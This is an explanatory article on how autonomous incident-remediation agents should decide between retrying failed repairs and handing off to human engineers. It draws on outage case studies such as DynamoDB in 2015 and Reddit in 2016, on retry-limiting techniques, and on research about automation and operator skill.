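# When autonomous remediation agents should retry and when they should hand off to humans

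## What a remediation agent decides after a failed repair

A remediation agent is a program that chooses and carries out repairs on a running computer service, such as an online shop's checkout. Traditionally, a monitoring system detects an incident, meaning an unplanned failure or slowdown, and pages an on-call engineer, who diagnoses the problem and restores the service. Operators have long used scripts for the simplest repairs, such as restarting a crashed process. Newer agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can read logs, infer a likely cause and choose a repair to suit it.

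Repairs often fail, whether a person or an agent makes them. After a failed attempt, the agent can try again, undo its changes, stop, or hand the incident to a person. It has to choose without being sure the attempt failed, because its only evidence is a check that may be wrong.

### The repair loop

Most designs share the same basic cycle:

1. Detect. An alert fires because some measurement, such as the share of failed requests, has crossed a threshold.
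2. Diagnose. The agent searches logs, measurements and recent changes for a likely cause.
3. Choose an action, such as a restart, a return to the previous release, or more servers.
4. Act.
5. Check whether the service has recovered. The check, or set of checks, is the verifier.
6. Close the incident if the verifier passes the repair. Otherwise retry, undo, stop or hand off.

Some versions are longer. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) adds a stage that merges duplicate alerts, a gate that decides whether a person must approve the action, and a final stage that records the episode for next time.

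Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, describe the cycle as a control problem. The service has a true state x, which nobody sees directly. The agent sees observations o (logs, measurements and traces of individual requests) and takes an action a from a permitted set. The next state depends on both x and a. The check in step 5 is therefore another observation and can miss the same things as the others. Every attempt also changes the system, so the agent faces a different problem when it retries.

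Suppose a shop's checkout service keeps a pool of 60 database connections. Because of a bug in the latest release, the service fails to return its connection to the pool whenever a customer's card is declined. With one declined card a minute, the pool is empty after an hour. New requests then time out waiting for a connection, which triggers an alert. The agent sees the time-outs and restarts the service, which gives it a fresh pool. Checkout works again, the alert clears, and the agent closes the incident, but the restart didn't fix the bug, so the alert returns an hour later.

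If the agent treats the new alert as a new incident, it will restart the service again, then again an hour later, and log a success each time. Real faults do recur like this. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) found one category of incident that recurred 11 times in 15 days at a Microsoft email service. So an agent needs some memory that outlasts the incident, at least to recognize when a problem has returned.

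### Mitigation and cause

The restart was a mitigation that restored service without fixing the bug, which is acceptable as a first move. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes Google engineers who mitigate first, often before they know why something broke, and look for the cause once users are happy.

Microsoft's engineers work in much the same way. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classified high-severity incidents by cause and by what ended them. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but code fixes ended only 7.6%. Engineers more often rolled back a change (15.2%) or improvised a fix for the symptom (22.4%). In Microsoft's other cloud services, improvised fixes ended more than half of the incidents.

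The agent's mistake in the checkout example was to close the incident after the restart. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a fault similar to the connection leak, in which a new release of a payment service fills a cache that never empties. Restarting the service may lower response times for a while, but rolling back the release removes the cause. Even after the rollback, they count the service as recovered only when it meets its performance target again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable level.

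A mitigation can also expose another fault. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, followed the coding agent Claude Code through eight database incidents in a live system that sends marketing messages. In one incident, a program loaded an entire audience into memory at once, and the operating system kept killing it. The first fix raised the memory limit from 2 to 4 gibibytes. This stopped the kills but left the wasteful code in place, and the system then ran far enough to hit a different problem, a time-out on a database lock. An agent that checked only whether the system was still failing might have undone a mitigation that worked.

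### Repeating an action or changing the plan

Whether to repeat an action depends a good deal on whether the fault is transient or persistent. A transient fault, such as a network link dropping for a few seconds or a burst of traffic, passes by itself. A persistent fault stays until somebody changes something. In the Microsoft data, 19.7% of the high-severity incidents ended without a repair, because the service's own resilience mechanisms brought it back or the abnormal readings stopped. In these cases, it is reasonable to wait and try the same action again. However, a service that was about to recover anyway will also recover after a useless restart, so some repairs are wrongly credited with fixing the fault.

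The connection leak is a persistent fault, but its symptom disappears for an hour after every restart, so an agent that watches for five minutes can't tell it from a transient one. The regular return of the alert is a clue, but a better one is the number of connections in use, which starts climbing again right after the restart.

Repeating the restart may still be right for a while. In *Failures and Fixes*, Sillito and Kutomi (2020) studied 30 incidents that people had handled. In one, engineers manually switched a database to its backup several times an hour until they had resolved the underlying problem. Sillito and Kutomi also suggest, as an example of useful automation, a rule for memory leaks that restarts a fleet of machines 20% at a time. Similarly, restarting checkout every 45 minutes would keep the shop open while somebody looks for the bug, but it becomes a problem if nobody is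 looking.

Between retrying and handing off, an agent can also repeat the action on a larger scale. *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* recommends restarting the smallest suspect component first and widening the restart if the failure persists. In its experiments, some objects leaked, staying in memory after the program had finished with them, until eventually only a restart of the whole Java runtime worked. A wider restart clears more leftover state than a narrow one, but the leak resumes as soon as the program is running again.

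A new plan should use what the failed attempt revealed. In a simulated outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, Google's agent proposes a restart, an engineer approves it, and the restart fails. The agent then notices that the affected job is the only one failing in its cluster. This suggests that the problem is in the job's own program or settings rather than in the cluster, and within two minutes of searching the agent finds an error in a recent configuration change. Similarly, in the checkout case, a restart that works for exactly one hour makes a one-off disturbance unlikely and gives the agent a reason to look at the latest release.

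New plans can be as wrong as old ones, though. Five of Pinto's eight incidents depended on several processes running at once, and in all five the agent began with a wrong diagnosis. It went through six explanations for slow message sending before it found the real one, a limit in a settings file that it could have read from the start. The lock time-out took three fixes and three deployments, and each run of the delivery pipeline lasted about twelve minutes. The agent ran mostly on a cheap open-weights model. A stronger one might have done better, but we can't tell from Pinto's data. When the agent had reasoned badly, new evidence corrected it, but further reflection did not. It often couldn't get that evidence because it could not query the live database itself. This is a fairly good reason to ask, before any retry, what the agent has learned since the last attempt.

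### Two ways the check can be wrong

A verifier can err by passing a repair when the fault or its damage remains (a false pass) or by rejecting a repair that worked.

The checkout restart produced a false pass because, five minutes later, only 5 of the 60 connections had leaked and every request succeeded. The error rate really was zero, so checking it more carefully would not have helped. Counting connections would have, since ten minutes of steady climbing under normal traffic is enough to raise suspicion. Checking only that the restart command ran without an error is even weaker than checking the error rate, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a successful response from a tool does not show that the service recovered.

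An agent can reuse the original alert to verify a repair, since it already exists, but alerts miss many faults. People, rather than monitors, first reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other services. Those figures don't directly measure how well checks work after a repair, but a monitor that could not detect a fault before the repair is unlikely to detect it afterwards.

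Sillito and Kutomi report a clear case of the opposite error. A new release had a bug in how it handled data in a shared cache. The engineer rightly suspected the release and began to roll it back. But the cache still held the bad data, so the old version seemed broken too, and he abandoned the rollback. The incident lasted hours, until the team deployed a fix for the bug.

An agent could also undo a correct repair to the checkout service. Suppose it rolls back the leaking release, but thousands of customers press "pay" again at the same moment, and errors stay high for a few minutes. The verifier marks the rollback as failed. If the agent's policy is to undo failed attempts, it then redeploys the leaking release.

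If the check wrongly passes a repair, the agent stops with the fault still in place, whereas if it wrongly rejects one, the agent keeps acting on a system that is already fixed. Each retry also gives a faulty check another chance to pass a failed repair.

The agent has to choose how long to watch before it decides. The engineers in Sillito and Kutomi's incidents checked that the symptoms returned to normal in the time they would expect, given what they believed the cause to be. Someone who suspects a brief network problem watches for a minute or two, while someone who suspects a leak watches for an hour or checks the connection count. This is sensible, but a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong watching time, which helps to hide the error.

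### What each choice costs

The agent is trading off three costs: continued downtime, harm from a wrong action, and an engineer's time and attention.

Downtime is the easiest harm to count. Google measures it in "bad customer minutes", and every attempt adds some, both while the agent acts and while it checks the result. A long check does little harm if the service is working while the agent watches, but a lot if customers are still locked out.

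Harm is harder to predict, and Sillito and Kutomi give several examples. One team's full restart disconnected millions of users, which the team accepted in order to recover. Another engineer, trying to speed up the copying of a database, accidentally deleted about 300 gigabytes of data. Simple automation also did damage when a load balancer's health checks failed on healthy machines during a partial outage. The load balancer removed them all from service, which made the outage total. On a smaller scale, Pinto's agent wrote code to retry a database operation after a deadlock, with an undo between tries, and the undo erased other work that the program had not yet saved. An agent's mistakes may also spread further than a person's. In *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's own systems, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn that the speed and scale at which an agent works can increase the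 damage from a wrong decision.

Handing off avoids some of that harm, but it takes a person's attention and usually adds downtime. Google's engineers typically aim to acknowledge a page within five minutes, and then they have to understand the problem. But a person may see what the agent can't. In Pinto's incidents, the wrong diagnoses were discovered only because a person knew enough to doubt the agent and demand better evidence.

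The balance between retrying and handing off changes during an incident. On the first checkout alert, a restart is an easy choice because it interrupts service briefly and may be all that is needed. On the second alert, another restart would still keep checkout working for an hour, but the agent now has good reason to think that restarts won't last. It is probably best for the agent to restart the service and page an engineer at the same time, so that the engineer has an hour to work before checkout fails again and a note of what has already been tried. The agent needs some limit that makes it consider handing off, and Bilal and colleagues recommend budgets on tool calls, time and risk for this purpose.

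### Fixed scripts and newly composed plans

A fixed script runs the same steps every time, so engineers can read it, test it and work out its blast radius (how much harm it could do if it is wrong). A rule-based system adds conditions ("if memory is above 90%, restart") but still chooses from a prewritten list. An agent built on a language model can put together a sequence that nobody has written down, which helps with unfamiliar failures but makes its behaviour harder to bound in advance. Ten permitted actions allow 10,000 possible four-step plans, before counting the settings for each step, and each plan may behave differently depending on the state of the system. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas give the example of a rollback that is generally safe, except while the service is receiving a configuration change. Approving every action separately doesn't solve this, because individually harmless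 steps can cause harm together. In one of Sillito and Kutomi's incidents, rolling back a faulty configuration produced an untested combination of settings and caused a further failure.

Designers therefore tend to narrow the agent's choices. Google's tool picks from a closed set of standard mitigations and cannot write free-form scripts. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* sends known failures to fixed rules and uses the language model only for cases that need a diagnosis. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) turns past resolutions into reusable playbooks, and its agent resolved recurring faults up to 2.1 times faster than one without a memory. The verifier matters even more in such a system, because if it wrongly passes a repair, such as restarting a leaking service, the repair can enter the playbook and the agent will reuse it.

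### How far autonomous repair has got

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) write that before language models, automated repair mostly went no further than sending the incident to the right team or recommending a solution. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) notes that the systems that did act mainly restarted or scaled applications, and were typically either fully manual or fully automatic.

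Research on language-model agents is still mostly about diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems and graded each by what it had done in tests, not by what its designers intended. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated by themselves but changed nothing, and two could act within preset limits without fresh approval. Those two were Nissist, tested with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and STRATUS, tested on benchmarks. Neither has been tested in a controlled production comparison that measured recovery and side effects.

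Bilal and colleagues reached a similar result with a different sample. Of 13 operational systems, eight were read-only. The other five could propose changes or carry them out within limits, but no evaluation covered the whole chain of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it and rolling it back. Such an evaluation would be the most useful evidence for deciding what an agent should do after a failed repair.

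Companies are somewhat ahead of the published experiments. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google already lets an agent repair minor incidents without approval. But the strongest evidence of outcomes that Zhao and colleagues found is for Narya, an older system without a language model that predicts failures in cloud machines and acts to prevent them. Its developers could measure its effect over fifteen months of production use largely because it had few actions to choose from.

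## The 2015 DynamoDB outage and the limits set on retries

Programs retried failed requests long before agents retried failed repairs, and engineers learned to limit these retries after they prolonged several large outages. One such outage began on 20 September 2015 in DynamoDB, a database that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs for its customers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes the outage.

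DynamoDB splits each customer's table into partitions and spreads them across many storage servers. An internal metadata service tracks which server holds which partitions. Each storage server requests an up-to-date list from this service regularly and after any network interruption. If the list doesn't arrive in time, the server stops taking customer traffic and retries its request for the list.

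In the months before the outage, many customers had adopted a new indexing feature that could double or triple the space a large table took up in these lists. Preparing the longest lists now took almost as long as the storage servers' timeout. AWS wasn't monitoring the size of the lists closely enough to notice.

At 2:19 a.m. Pacific time, a brief network fault affected some of the storage servers, which then all requested their lists at the same time. The metadata service slowed down, its replies missed the time limit, and the servers retried. Healthy servers making routine checks couldn't get a reply in time either, so they also stopped serving customers and began to retry. By 2:37 the error rate was higher than at any time in the previous three years, and it settled at about 55%.

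The engineers tried to add capacity to the metadata service. This was the right remedy, but several attempts failed because the commands had to go through the same overloaded service. At 5:06 they decided to pause requests to the service. Retries fell, and the engineers were able to add capacity and let the traffic back in. By 7:10 DynamoDB was working again for most customers.

Repeating the capacity command could not work until something reduced the load, and the step that reduced it made matters worse at first. By 5:45 the engineers had turned off DynamoDB's traffic so that the metadata service could recover. Amazon's message-queue service, which until then had seen only slightly more errors than usual, began to fail much more often. AWS's monitoring service also failed to record many measurements from 5:51 until 7:10. A remediation agent that checked its work at 6:00 would have seen more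 errors than before, with gaps in the data, and might well have wrongly turned the traffic back on.

The overall error rate was also misleading after the recovery. It stayed between 0.15% and 0.25%, which AWS attributed to routine clean-up. But one metadata partition still wasn't carrying its full share of traffic, and a small number of customers had error rates far above that average. AWS realized this only as support cases came in on Monday.

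### Why the overload outlasted the network fault

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gives a general account of outages like this one. In a metastable failure, an event pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour keeps it there after the event ends. In 2015 the event was the network fault, and the retries kept the failure going.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates the effect with a single server. The server handles 10 requests a second on average and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for a reply and retry up to three times. The load rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and a queue builds up. The load then returns to 9.5, but 600 seconds later the queue still hasn't drained.

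Once about 90 requests are waiting, a new one takes 9 seconds to reach the front, and by then its client has given up and sent another copy. The server stays just as busy, but much of its work is on requests that nobody is waiting for. If every attempt timed out, retries would raise the load from 9.5 requests a second to 38. When Alvaro and colleagues cut new requests to 8 a second, the queue drained quickly.

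That server was running close to its limit, but retries can also keep a server overloaded when it normally has spare capacity. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server with the same capacity and a normal load of only 5 requests a second. Its clients waited 5 seconds and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server still hadn't recovered when the simulation ended half an hour later. Each request could be attempted six times, so a load of half the server's capacity could become three times its capacity.

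The server recovered when Isaacs and colleagues shortened its queue from 150 places to 35. At 10 requests a second, a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, while a full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, which is short enough for the server to answer accepted requests in time. A longer queue can therefore make this kind of failure worse.

For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found that metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. They studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations in detail, including the DynamoDB outage, and found that retries had sustained more than half of them. The public reports mostly cover severe outages, so they don't show how often retries do harm in general, but they suggest that retries commonly prolong large outages.

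Recovering from a cascading failure usually means reducing the load, often by a lot. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Going back to 9,000 almost certainly won't help, because most of the servers are now down and the rest are taking all the traffic. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load may have to fall to about 1,000. An agent that cuts the load slightly and sees no quick improvement could abandon the right action when it needs to cut further.

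### How retries multiply across layers

Large services are usually built in layers, and each layer may retry failed requests on its own. Suppose a web page calls a frontend, the frontend calls a backend, and the backend queries a database. The page, frontend and backend each make up to four attempts. If the database is down, the backend queries it four times before reporting a failure. The frontend then calls the backend three more times, and each call causes another four queries, making 16. The page also calls the frontend four times, so one click causes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database queries.

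When each of *n* layers makes up to *a* attempts, a single request can produce *aⁿ* attempts at the bottom layer. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes a case where five layers making three attempts each multiply the load on the database by 243.

Those are worst cases, and the average depends on how often queries fail. If each query fails independently with probability p, the three layers act like a single loop of up to 64 attempts. The average number of queries per click is then

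1 + p + p² + … + p⁶³ = (1 − p⁶⁴) / (1 − p).

When half of the queries fail, each click causes an average of only 2 queries. The average rises to 10 when 90% fail, 47 when 99% fail, and 64 when all of them do. Layered retries therefore look harmless at moderate failure rates but add the most load when the database is least able to handle it. In a real overload, the extra queries also raise the failure rate.

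Google's *Handling Overload* recommends retrying only in the layer directly above the one that refused the request. When that layer gives up, it returns an error meaning "overloaded; don't retry", and the layers above pass the failure on.

### Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers

The simplest limit is to wait longer after each failure. This is exponential backoff, and it usually comes with jitter, a random variation in the wait that stops thousands of clients from retrying at the same moment. The libraries that AWS supplies to programmers choose each wait with a formula given in AWS's *Retry behavior*:

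delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 s, base × 2^retry)

Here *retry* is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on. The base is 50 milliseconds for transient errors, such as a dropped connection, and 1 second when the service rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit. These values became the default on 10 November 2026, though availability varies by library.

By default, the libraries make at most three attempts, counting the original request. The two waits after transient errors together average 75 milliseconds, which spreads the retries out a little but doesn't reduce their number. If a service is down for an hour, almost every client will use all three attempts, regardless of jitter.

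A retry budget directly limits the number of retries. Google allows three attempts per request and lets each client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. With the three-attempt limit alone, a badly overloaded service can receive nearly three times its normal traffic. Adding the 10% limit reduces this to about 1.1 times. Google reasons that clients won't need many retries if only a few servers are overloaded, and that retries won't help if most are.

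AWS's libraries get a similar result with a token bucket, which retries drain and successes refill. The bucket holds 500 tokens. A retry after a transient error takes 14, and a request that succeeds the first time returns 1. In a total outage, a full bucket allows 35 retries, after which the client sends each new request only once. Such a retry used to take 5 tokens, so a full bucket allowed 100. AWS raised this to 14 so that clients would stop retrying sooner in a long outage and give the service a better chance to recover.

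A circuit breaker goes further and blocks all calls to a failing service once errors pass a threshold, usually letting a few through later to test whether the service has recovered. The Amazon Builders' Library favors token buckets because circuit breakers give the system a second mode of behavior that is hard to test and can slow recovery. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) discusses a compromise suggested by readers, in which the breaker blocks retries but not first attempts.

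### Limits on restarts

Some widely used systems also limit how often they restart a crashed program, which is closer to what a remediation agent does. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines, waits longer between successive restarts. Its long-standing default is 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of five minutes, and the wait returns to 10 seconds once the program has run for ten minutes without trouble. It doesn't limit the total number of restarts, so a broken program can keep crashing and restarting for days.

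On most Linux machines, systemd supervises background services. By default, it refuses to start a service again after five starts in ten seconds. In the programming language Erlang, processes called supervisors restart the processes below them. By default, a supervisor allows one restart in five seconds. If another is needed within that time, it shuts down everything below it and then itself. This passes the failure to its own supervisor, which may restart a larger part of the program or pass the failure up again.

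Erlang's rule is the closest of the three to a handoff, because it passes the problem on when the limit is reached. Kubernetes and systemd leave the service waiting or stopped, and people may not find out unless a separate alert fires.

None of these defaults would catch the leaking checkout service described earlier, which fails an hour after every restart. Kubernetes resets its delay well before then, and one restart an hour is far below the limit in systemd or Erlang. These limits are meant for programs that crash almost immediately. To catch a slow leak, an agent needs to count restarts over a much longer period and, for instance, page an engineer at the third restart in a day.

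### What carries over to repairs

Retries also multiply across layers with remediation agents. If a restart tool makes three attempts, the agent calls it up to three times, and a scheduler launches a failed agent up to three times, one incident can produce 27 restarts. It is safer to let only one layer retry and have the others report the failure.

Budgets should also cover more than one incident. Suppose a network fault breaks 200 services, and each has an agent that may restart it three times. Together the agents can make 600 restarts in a few minutes without any of them exceeding its limit. A shared budget like Google's 10% rule would let agents work freely when few services need repair and stop them when many do. That many failures at once probably have a common cause that restarting single services won't fix.

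Sorting errors before retrying also helps. AWS's libraries never retry a request that failed because the caller lacked permission, and an agent whose repair fails for that reason should normally hand off at once. If the repair command times out, as the capacity commands did in 2015, the agent should check whether its tools depend on the service it is trying to fix.

The same numbers don't suit remediation agents, though, because the limits were designed for operations that are quick, identical and safe to repeat. A retried request takes milliseconds, whereas a repair can take many minutes to deploy. Waiting between attempts gives an overloaded service time to recover, but if the fault is persistent, it only adds downtime.

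Google's limit of three attempts also relies on each retry probably reaching a different server, which makes three refusals decent evidence that the whole data centre is overloaded. Three failed restarts of the same service give the agent much less information, because they all test the same fix. An agent might reasonably stop restarting the service after one failure and still try a rollback. The number of attempts worth making depends on how likely each is to work and how much delay or harm it could cause, so it can't be taken from a default for web requests.

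The biggest difference is that a repair changes the system. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, retrying an operation with side effects is unsafe unless the operation is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. A command that times out may still have taken effect, so if an agent repeats a command to add ten servers, the service may end up with twenty extra. A command to set the number of servers to 40 is safe to repeat, at least if nobody else has changed the number in the meantime. Some AWS operations accept a token that identifies a repeated request, so that the service carries it out only once.

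Even so, this only prevents duplicate commands. Restarting a service twice on purpose has effects both times. Each restart may disconnect users, or empty a cache and send more traffic to the database behind it. The first restart may therefore cause the second to fail.

Repairs can also keep a failure going without any retried requests. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager was meant to keep a minimum number of worker machines active. When a worker stopped sending its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several workers crashed, the others became too overloaded to send their signals, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Workers were quick to put to sleep but slow to wake, so by the time the replacements were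 ready, too few workers were active to share the load, and the replacements became overloaded too. The cycle continued even after the crashed machines had recovered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the manager so that it wakes a replacement first and delays putting the suspect worker to sleep. The delay has to be longer than the waking time plus the time the manager waits for a missing signal. If the old worker is healthy after all, the manager can keep it. They proved that this version stabilizes after a shock, but only for a simplified model of the cluster in which overload ends as soon as enough workers are active. An agent replacing servers could also start the new server before shutting down the suspect one, and it would need to allow for startup time before deciding that the repair had failed.

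## The 2016 Reddit outage and the handoff from automation to people

On 11 August 2016, Reddit went down for about an hour and a half because a program restarted an autoscaler that engineers had switched off. An autoscaler adds servers when traffic is heavy and removes them when it is light. Reddit's also replaced servers that seemed to have failed. Neil Williams, who led Reddit's infrastructure team, explained the outage in a 2017 talk, *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*.

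Each server ran a small program that registered it in ZooKeeper, a shared store that programs use to coordinate with one another. If a server was missing from ZooKeeper, the autoscaler treated it as unhealthy. Reddit was moving to a newer type of network at AWS, and the ZooKeeper cluster was the last part to move. The engineers planned to:

1. Start a new ZooKeeper cluster on the new network.
2. Stop the autoscaler.
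3. Switch every server's registration to the new cluster.
4. Switch the autoscaler to the new cluster.
5. Start the autoscaler again.

They were about a third of the way through step 3 when about a third of Reddit's servers shut down. Every half hour, a program called Puppet checked that the autoscaler's machine matched the settings on file. The settings called for a running autoscaler, so Puppet started it. The autoscaler was still reading the old cluster, which no longer listed the servers that had already switched, so it terminated them all.

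The autoscaler terminated the servers in 16 seconds, according to Reddit's own account, quoted in *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*. Williams's slides, *Reddit's Architecture* (2017), put the loss at hundreds of servers, so the autoscaler was terminating at least a dozen a second, too fast for anyone to step in.

The web servers were fairly easy to replace, and the autoscaler launched the new ones. But it had also terminated many of the cache servers, which keep frequently used data in memory so that most requests never reach the databases. Their replacements started empty, so requests swamped the databases. The engineers had to refill the caches gradually, and the site stayed slow for another hour and a half.

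### Keeping automation off while people work

Puppet worked as designed. The engineers had stopped the autoscaler but hadn't changed the settings that made Puppet keep it running. Their plan was safe only if they could finish step 4 before Puppet's next run, so a quick rehearsal might well have gone smoothly.

When people take control of a system, every program that can change it needs a way to detect this and must stay off until people hand control back. Stopping one program isn't enough if another can restart it. Williams suggests that the engineers could also have put an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, so that the script would quit immediately no matter what started it.

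A more general solution is a lock that a program must check before every action. The research agent STRATUS uses one to keep its own agents from making changes at the same time. For a handoff to a person, the check is probably safest in the tool that carries out the commands, such as the one that terminates servers, because there it also covers programs that the engineers have forgotten about.

A lock doesn't stop a command that is already running. If an agent finds the lock free and begins a three-minute deployment, and an engineer takes the lock a minute later, the agent has to cancel the deployment or tell the engineer that it is still under way. Locks that expire automatically are also risky. A half-hour lock could have caused the same outage at Reddit by releasing the autoscaler in the middle of the migration. A lock that never expires may keep the automation off for weeks if somebody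 forgets it, but reminding the person who holds the lock is better than releasing it automatically.

Reddit also limited how many servers its next autoscaler can act on at once, and made it check whether the service on a server is working, not only whether the server has registered. The limit helps even when nobody has set a lock. If a third of the servers seem to fail within seconds, the most likely explanation is a fault in whatever is reporting on them. The limit will sometimes block a large repair that is needed, so the autoscaler should hand off to a person when it reaches the limit. Limits are also useful when automation adds servers. O'Reilly's *Governor*, an excerpt from a book on software design, gives the example of a job scheduler that launches far too many servers to meet a deadline and still misses it.

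Some automatic repairs are part of the service itself, and engineers can set them off by accident. Earlier in 2016, a huge discussion of a news event was slowing down comments across Reddit, so engineers moved it to a separate queue. New comments then overtook older ones still waiting in the main queue, and some replies arrived before the comments they answered. Reddit's software had an automatic repair that rebuilt the discussion's structure, and every page view requested another rebuild. The requests filled the memory of the system that ran all the queues, and voting, commenting and posting froze across the site. The engineers had to restart the system, which lost the waiting messages. Reddit now caps the length of each queue.

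### How often people have to step in

*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) describes how the VOID, a public database of software incident reports, studied automation's role in those incidents. The researchers searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "retry storm". This left 459 reports, which they narrowed to 189 by reading and coding them.

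The codes recorded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it. Two more covered manual intervention and follow-up tasks. One incident could have several codes. In the Reddit outage, for instance, the autoscaler contributed to the problem and helped to solve it, and the team built a safer version as a follow-up task.

People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents. The VOID (2024) adds in its announcement of the study that automation sometimes made repairs harder, for example by interfering with access to logs.

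The 75% figure covers only published incidents, so it is not automation's failure rate. Companies rarely publish a report when an automatic repair works and no customer notices. Suppose automation handles 1,000 faults in a year and repairs 980 of them unnoticed. The other 20 become public incidents, and people have to step in for 15. People would then have intervened in 75% of the published incidents but only 1.5% of all faults.

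The reports also vary widely in depth. The VOID collects everything from social media posts to full postmortems, and a two-line status update may mention neither the automation nor the engineer who fixed the problem. The study came out in February 2024, so it mostly covers autoscalers, load balancers and scripts rather than agents built on language models. Still, the study gives good reason to think that when automation is involved in an incident serious enough to publish, a person usually has to help end it. Teams should therefore plan for handoffs even if their agent rarely needs one.

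### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The person who receives a handoff may be less prepared than before the automation arrived. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She points out that designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave operators with the rest. When the automation fails, something unusual is probably wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal. But operators build their skill on ordinary work, which the automation now does. After years of watching a machine, a former expert may have become a beginner again. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills.

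Suppose a team of eight engineers handles 40 incidents a month, or five each. If an agent resolves 90% of them, the engineers handle the remaining four, or one each every two months. Those four are also likely to be the hardest of the 40.

Supervising the agent isn't much of a substitute for practice. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument that an unskilled supervisor wouldn't know what to look for. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. An agent that restarts the leaking checkout service every hour hides the leak in this way, and if the leak gets worse, the engineers may not hear of it until restarts no longer help. Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems should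 fail obviously.

The usual reply is that routine pages wear people out. An engineer who gets up at 3 a.m. to restart checkout for the tenth time learns almost nothing from it and will work worse the next day. *DevOps Modernization* (2026) summarizes an industry panel whose speakers agreed that AI should first spare engineers from sorting through alerts without context, though this is practitioners' opinion, not a measurement. Bainbridge accepts part of this argument, noting that frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience but too many at once confuse them.

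Experiments support both sides. Strauch (2017), in a later paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, describes research in which people who controlled a system by hand noticed its failures better than people who monitored an automated one. Strauch considers the problems Bainbridge raised still unresolved. But two studies Bainbridge reviews suggest that automation helps most when people are busy. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In the other, pilots said that with an autopilot they planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to fly it at the same time. In another experiment, a computer aid added work and made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions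 themselves and then had to check the computer's too.

These results come from pilots and operators of continuous processes, so they are only indirect evidence about on-call engineers. Engineers also learn about their systems by building and changing them, which may slow the loss of skill, but that work won't necessarily teach them to diagnose a failure under pressure.

Both concerns can be right, because a team needs practice but doesn't have to get it from pages at night. An agent can do the tenth restart while engineers handle some daytime incidents. Bainbridge similarly suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, and recommends simulators where that isn't practical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general ways of solving problems rather than specific responses. Bainbridge also suggests that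 the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in. A team should therefore run more drills as its agent improves, even though they will look less necessary.

### What a handoff should contain

Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An on-call engineer gets no such time and may be asleep when the page arrives. The handoff has to make up for some of this. For the leaking checkout service, which fails about an hour after each restart, an agent might write:

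| Part of the handoff | Example |
|---|---|
| Actions taken | Restarted checkout at 14:02 and 15:05. Both restarts cleared the errors. No other changes. |
| Current state at 15:15 | Payments are working. Ten of the 60 database connections are stuck, and the number is rising by one a minute. Checkout will probably fail at about 16:05. |
| Hypotheses ruled out | Database failure: other services are using the database normally. Traffic surge: requests are at their usual level. Not yet checked: the release at 13:00. |
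| What can still be undone | The 13:00 release can go back to the previous version. The restarts can't be undone. |
| Who holds control | The agent, until an engineer accepts. If nobody has accepted by 15:55, it will restart checkout once more. After an engineer accepts, it will change nothing. |

The list of actions matters because people can do damage if they don't know what the automation has already done. In 2011, Reddit's engineers kept waking up to alerts that one of their backup databases had stopped copying the main one. They removed the backup, rebuilt it from the main database and went back to bed. The next day, some pages crashed because they referred to posts that no longer existed.

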